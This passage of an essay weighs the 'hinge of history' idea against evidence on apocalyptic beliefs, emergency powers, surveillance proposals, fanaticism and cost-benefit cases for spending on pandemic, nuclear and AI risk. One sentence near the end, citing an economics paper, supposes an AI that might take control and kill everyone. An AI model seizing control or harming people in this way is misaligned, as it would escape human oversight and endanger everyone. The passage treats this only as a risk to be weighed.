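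Slow damage is also a problem for models that treat each century's risk as independent, because they assume that humanity emerges from a crisis as strong as before. If crises weaken society, the risk in each century depends on what happened in earlier ones, and a civilisation can survive several dangerous periods but be less safe after each. The hinge hypothesis could still be true of a whole century if most of the weakening happened in it, but it would be much harder to defend for a particular decade or a single invention.

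### How people respond to the idea that the end is near

Believing that the end is near could make people act or give up. Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan studied this in *End of world beliefs are common*. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people to develop a questionnaire, then surveyed another 1,409 in a study whose plan they had registered in advance. The participants were Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

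According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, the questionnaire measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think a divine or supernatural force will, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad. The researchers also asked how large people thought the risk was from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological threats, how much of each risk they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action to prevent it. One such action was spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, according to IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*.

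UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action. Those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a personal part to play and that a utopia will follow.

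Other research also suggests that beliefs about control matter. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* cites evidence that people who think human effort can change society are more likely to see climate change as real, man-made and threatening. In five studies reported by PsyPost, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul accepted end-of-the-world scenarios more readily than others did. But *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a 2026 study of several countries, calls the evidence on end-times beliefs and climate attitudes mixed, and mentions young American evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal.

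The hinge hypothesis combines several of these beliefs: the danger is close, human inventions cause it, people now alive can affect the outcome and, in Parfit's version, a great future will follow if they succeed. Billet's results suggest that the first two beliefs encourage support for action, while his remark to DW suggests that the others may make the danger easier to live with. But his survey did not cover the hypothesis itself. It also measured beliefs people already held, so it can't show whether persuading someone that the end is near would change what she supports. People who are anxious by nature might both expect the end and favour drastic measures.

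What people say in a survey can also be very different from what they do. In May 2012, 8% of people in an international Ipsos poll said the world would end that December. According to the University of Oxford's *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024), few seem to have worried much about it, let alone taken out large loans they never expected to repay.

Experiments that give people different messages about extinction would be better evidence, but they are scarce. ORI describes the existing research as scanty and plans to run some of these experiments, along with national surveys, in *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025. Until such experiments have results, nobody can say with much confidence whether talk of a decisive century motivates people, frightens them or leaves them unmoved.

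### Exceptional powers and haste

Even if the message does move people to act, they may support dangerous measures. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify powers that voters would otherwise refuse them, a tendency they call the "Stomp Reflex". Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it helped to create a surveillance system that is still in use. The danger of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack, and to hide much of its military policy from voters. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after allowing for the severity of each disaster. This suggests that emergency powers may make disasters deadlier, though governments may also turn to them when their response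 is already failing.

If the future contains astronomical value, almost any sacrifice today can seem worth a slightly better chance of reaching it. Cremer and Kemp think an ambitious ruler could use this reasoning to justify such sacrifices, though they do not accuse most people who believe in that future value of wanting to reason this way.

Their main example is Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and suggests that one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He argues that if people keep inventing, they will at some point gain abilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets far better at preventive policing and global governance. In one version of this policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials send drones or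 police when someone seems to be making a weapon.

Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states most likely to create such dangers would also run the surveillance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković offers his ideas as additions to Bostrom's, but he also warns that repression can create people who want to destroy civilisation. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel cannot show how often this happens, but the possibility matters because if surveillance stopped 90% of attacks and made ten times as many people attempt them, the number of successful attacks would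 stay the same.

A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay, defended Bostrom by pointing out that he says surveillance would be necessary only if a certain kind of weapon existed, so the case for it is only as strong as the probability that the hypothesis is true. This is a fair reading. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published the argument with policy recommendations and promoted it in a talk with more than 2.5 million views, so he can't treat it as a mere thought experiment. A ruler who wanted surveillance powers could also cite his conclusion without the condition.

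The framing can also encourage haste. If failing to develop advanced technology counts as an existential catastrophe, then stopping is no safer than going on, and people can only argue about what to build first. Cremer and Kemp think this is why *The Precipice* recommends research on safe AI over delaying or banning the technology. They reply that countries have stopped developing a technology before. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty against changing the weather for military purposes seems to have ended most such research. But changing the weather had not won a war for any country, and countries would lose far more by giving up AI, so the treaty is weak evidence that they would agree to do so.

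None of this is a reason to keep quiet about real emergencies. Cremer and Kemp call the study of global catastrophes vital. Their account of nuclear secrecy supports speaking openly, because voters who know little about a danger cannot control how officials respond to it. They recommend putting proposals before assemblies of ordinary citizens, and report that people who discuss a threat at length often become more concerned and more willing to act.

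Assemblies take time, however, and the Cuban missile crisis lasted less than two weeks. For dangers that develop that fast, a democracy has to decide beforehand who may use emergency powers and when those powers expire.

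## How should the evidence and the doubts be weighed in setting priorities?

Governments and donors have to decide what to fund before anyone settles the arguments over priors, bias and models. They can still work out how much each doubt should shift their views, and which choices they would change if this century turned out to be no more decisive than others.

### How bias limits the evidence

Suppose that people in a fraction q of ordinary centuries would also have found strong-looking signs that their own time was decisive. Even if people at a truly decisive time were certain to see such signs, the Bayes factor could be at most

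1 / q

MacAskill guesses that one ordinary century in a hundred would look decisive. If so, the evidence can multiply the odds that this century is decisive by at most 100. If one in three would, the limit is 3, about the strength he gives the evidence from a typical clinical trial. The table applies both factors to three priors from the earlier debate.

| Prior | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 100 |
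|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.15% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 84% |

The table shows how sensitive the result is to the prior and to the evidence. Within a row, the stronger evidence raises the probability by a factor of 33 at most, while moving from the top row to the bottom raises it almost a millionfold or more. The table does not give the probability that this century is decisive, because its priors concern different claims. The first is one of MacAskill's priors for being among the million most influential people who will ever live. The other two are Ord's priors for extinction or lock-in happening this century, one counted in centuries and the other in people.

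Nobody can measure q precisely. Only about a hundred centuries have passed since farming began. Even if nobody in any of them had evidence as good as ours, Laplace's rule of succession would put q at about 1%, so counting past centuries cannot justify a factor much above 100. A higher factor requires evidence that ordinary centuries, including future ones, could not produce. If people in later centuries also have weapons that could kill everyone, today's nuclear warheads are no evidence that this century matters more than theirs.

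A reader who distrusts the evidence because so many people have been wrong about their own times should correct for that only once. If she starts with a prior of 1 in 20 and a factor of 100, she gets 84%. Lowering the factor to 10 to allow for past false alarms gives 34%. If she then lowers the prior to 1 in 200 for the same reason, she gets 5%, and most of that second drop is a mistake. People who believe this century is decisive can make the opposite error. Ord's 1 in 20 comes from counting people, so it already reflects how many are alive now, and believers should not cite population growth as further evidence.

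### How much belief does action require?

Even a few per cent may be enough to act on. In Thorstad's models, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 0.1 centuries of value if the risk never falls, and 160 if it drops to 0.01% a century after two dangerous centuries. Someone who gives the second model a 1% chance and the first 99% should value the cut at

0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 1.7 centuries

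This is 17 times the cut's value at constant risk, and about 94% of it comes from a model she thinks almost certainly false. If she gave that model only a 1 in 1,600 chance of being true, the cut would still be worth twice its value at constant risk.

The result depends on the kind of perilous period she has in mind. If the danger lasts twenty centuries instead of two, the cut is worth only 3 centuries in that model, and her average falls to 0.13. Replying to a reader, Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a short perilous period followed by permanent safety can often make reducing risk astronomically valuable. But he found it easier to imagine the risk falling for a while and then rising again, because people will keep inventing weapons and irresponsible leaders will keep gaining power. He said few quantities rise sharply, fall to almost nothing and stay there permanently,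 so without a specific argument that risk will do this, he might put the chance below one in a billion. Another reader thought even 1 in 100,000 was far too low, and offered Thorstad a bet at 2,000 to 1 that he would change his mind within ten years.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has studied several of these assumptions. Its report *Charting the precipice* examines the case for putting existential risk first if we live in a time of perils. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series that includes this report, describes the premises of that case as controversial. In another report from the series, Arvo Muñoz Morán found that the value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts. This value became astronomical only if the value of the future grew cubically or along an S-shaped curve, perhaps through settling other planets.

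Whether a 1% chance is enough also depends on what else the money could buy. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. In one of their three models, it costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years with a population of 10 billion. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes. If the programme lowers biological risk for only one century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life saved.

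Someone who gives the original estimate a 1% chance of being right, and Thorstad's estimate a 99% chance, should expect the programme to cost about $1,700 to $4,800 per year of life saved. That is a bargain for a government that values a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, but a poor deal for a donor who can save one for about $100 through the best health charities, the benchmark Thorstad uses. For the programme to match those charities, the donor would have to give the original estimate between an 18% and a 50% chance of being right.

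### Should a small chance decide everything?

Many people object to letting an unlikely model determine the answer. If a large enough prize can make up for any small probability, then you should hand your wallet to a stranger who promises to create enough happy lives in return, however little you believe him. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Thorstad cites Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith as critics of such gambles. One way to avoid them is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Another is to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In Rethink Priorities' series, the top-ranked cause often depended on the kind and strength of risk aversion the researchers assumed.

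One reply is that a 1% chance is far higher than the chance that the stranger's promise is true. Americans wear seat belts even though their chance of dying in a car accident in the next ten years is only about 0.1%. This answers the objection for a government that can noticeably change the risk, but not for a single donor, whose money has only a tiny chance of saving humanity even if this century is certain to be decisive.

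One problem with ignoring chances below a threshold is that donors would judge the same project differently depending on how many people fund it. Suppose a million people could together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each would have a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference. If everyone ignored chances that small, nobody would give, although all of them might gladly pay their share if a government collected it.

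Anyone who counts small chances of great benefit must also count small chances of great harm. Research meant to prevent a pandemic, for example, could start one. If work in the short perilous period has a 75% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 25% chance of raising it by as much, its expected value falls from 160 centuries to 80. At even odds, its expected value is zero. A tiny chance of an enormous future is therefore a reason to act only if there are also grounds for thinking the action is more likely to help than to hurt.

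Thorstad prefers to remove zeros from the longtermist's estimate one doubt at a time rather than rely on a threshold. If the best work on the far future seems 10^15 times as good as the best work on present problems, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a time of perils reduces that factor to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory behind the estimate, or about whether the future will be good, reduce it further. This method is reasonable as long as the doubts are separate, since overlapping doubts would remove the same zero twice. People who agree about the time of perils can still disagree about what to do because they start with different estimates.

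### A case that needs no special century

A government can avoid much of this dispute because a catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, they calculate a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in the next century and about 1.85% in the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

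One proposed package of measures includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that searches wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. Its proponents expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

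The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes the lives saved worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year, as though the government paid everything at the start and saved nobody until the tenth year. That leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion is the benefit to Americans already alive. They think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

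The least certain figure is how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies the claim but is not evidence for it. To break even, the package must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. If they have estimated that risk ten times too high, the package would have to remove a third of the actual risk.

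The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can rest on the cost of Covid rather than forecasts of something worse. One estimate puts that cost at $16 trillion for the United States, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

The package may not be the best use of a donation, even though it passes a government's test. If it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 per life. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. GiveWell estimated that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. The best measures in the package may save lives for much less than the package's average cost, but a donor who cares only about people alive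 today would need to identify those measures before choosing catastrophe prevention over malaria prevention.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should not base policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Ord disagreed because someone can value future people as highly as present ones and still limit the sacrifices that anyone may demand. The reply was that a government cannot use such views to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending.

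They think that governments would lose little safety by following the ordinary test. The measures that matter most for the far future mostly pass it, and once a government has paid for those, further measures achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

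Shelters in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception, since they would save few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let voters decide how much to give to future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters.

Economists have made similar calculations for AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of life that implies people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* estimates that removing the risk completely would be worth 10% of consumption or more every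 year, even to people as sceptical of the danger as the computer scientist Yann LeCun. No available measure would remove the risk completely, so Jones's lower figure is a better guide for a budget because it allows for spending that only partly works.

MacAskill doubts that we live at the hinge of history, but he does not think this makes work on extinction or AI pointless. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he finds it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into the work that would be best at the hinge, whether they give the hypothesis a 30% chance or only 0.1%. He expects the probability they assign to affect mainly how they divide money among that work, saving, and building a movement. His argument, unlike Shulman and Thornley's, relies on the value of the far future, so the objection about small chances applies to it.

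### Which mistake costs more?

People who treat an ordinary century as decisive waste money, and may give up freedoms or useful inventions for nothing. People who treat a decisive century as ordinary may lose the whole future. If acting unnecessarily costs F and failing to act when it matters costs M, acting has the lower expected cost when the probability that the century is decisive is above

F / (F + M)

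A safeguard that wastes 1 unit in an ordinary century and prevents a loss of 1,000 in a decisive one is worth having if the probability that this century is decisive is above about 0.1%. For a worldwide surveillance system that prevents the same loss but does 200 units of harm in an ordinary century, the threshold is about 17%. These figures assume both measures work. If each has only a one in ten chance of preventing the loss, the thresholds rise to about 1% and 67%.

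The comparison favours caution about extinction, because nobody would be left to correct an underestimate of the risk, while a government that stockpiles masks for a pandemic that never comes only loses some money. But some false alarms also do irreversible harm. Rulers might use one to set up a police state that later generations cannot remove. A donor who spends everything in 2030 has nothing left if the decisive moment comes in 2130. Each false alarm also makes people less likely to listen to the next warning.

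Many choices do not depend on whether the century is special. Taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, making laboratories safer and watching for new pathogens protect people in an ordinary century as well as a decisive one. MacAskill thinks research in social science and in moral and political philosophy would have been a good investment at many earlier times and still is. But if the decisive event is only a few years away, such research may produce results too late to use, and narrower work on the danger would be better.

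How fast a donor should spend depends on whether this century is decisive. MacAskill points out that even an enormously influential present is no reason to spend now if a later time will be more influential. Shulman and Thornley's argument shows that governments should buy more safety, but it doesn't help a donor decide when to spend, because it doesn't show that her money would do more good this year than in fifty years.

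Stopping a valuable technology also requires more confidence than adding safeguards to it. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone when it took control. A planner seeking the most good for society should allow it only if the chance of that were below 0.28%. Even the superforecasters in the existential risk tournament gave a higher chance of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%. But as in Jones's earlier model, the threshold depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth, and it is of little use unless somebody can stop every developer.

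### Dividing the money

Few large funders base all their giving on one view of how decisive this century is. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds work on global health and farm animals as well as on AI and pandemics. In 2025, Founders Pledge had one fund for patient giving and another for urgent needs.

A funder might divide a budget like this for two different reasons. First, the best projects in each field are funded first, so a funder should move on to another field once the next dollar would do more good there. Second, a funder who is unsure about basic moral or factual questions may want to give each plausible view a share, so that no single view gets the whole budget just because more would be at stake if it were true.

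Maximizing expected good and dividing money by probability can lead to very different budgets. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that this century is decisive. If it is, a dollar spent on projects based on that view does 100 times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere, and if it isn't, that dollar does no good. On average, those projects are then ten times as good. If each doubling of spending in a field adds the same amount of good, she should give them about 91% of her money under the first rule. If she instead gives each view a share equal to its probability, they get 10%. This second rule protects her from fanaticism, but the budget can depend on how she lists the views. Splitting the sceptics into those who would save the money and those who would spend it on fighting malaria changes nothing as long as their combined probability stays at 90%. If she gave every view on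 her list an equal share, however, the same split would cut the share for projects based on a decisive century from a half to a third.

Organisations can also specialise and leave others to cover the alternatives. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI. This can make sense even for people who are unsure that AI will make this century decisive, as long as other charities keep working on the alternatives. But if too many organisations make the same choice at once, the field as a whole will concentrate on AI and neglect the alternatives, which each of them meant to avoid.

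Budgets also should not simply follow the size of each danger. Ord's estimate for AI is about three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, yet Shulman and Thornley list roughly $320 billion in spending, of which about $300 billion would go to biosecurity and up to $10 billion to AI. Vaccines and a national monitoring network are expensive, and governments know how to buy them. At the time of Shulman and Thornley's estimate, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe, so even $10 billion over a decade would have increased that spending at least tenfold.
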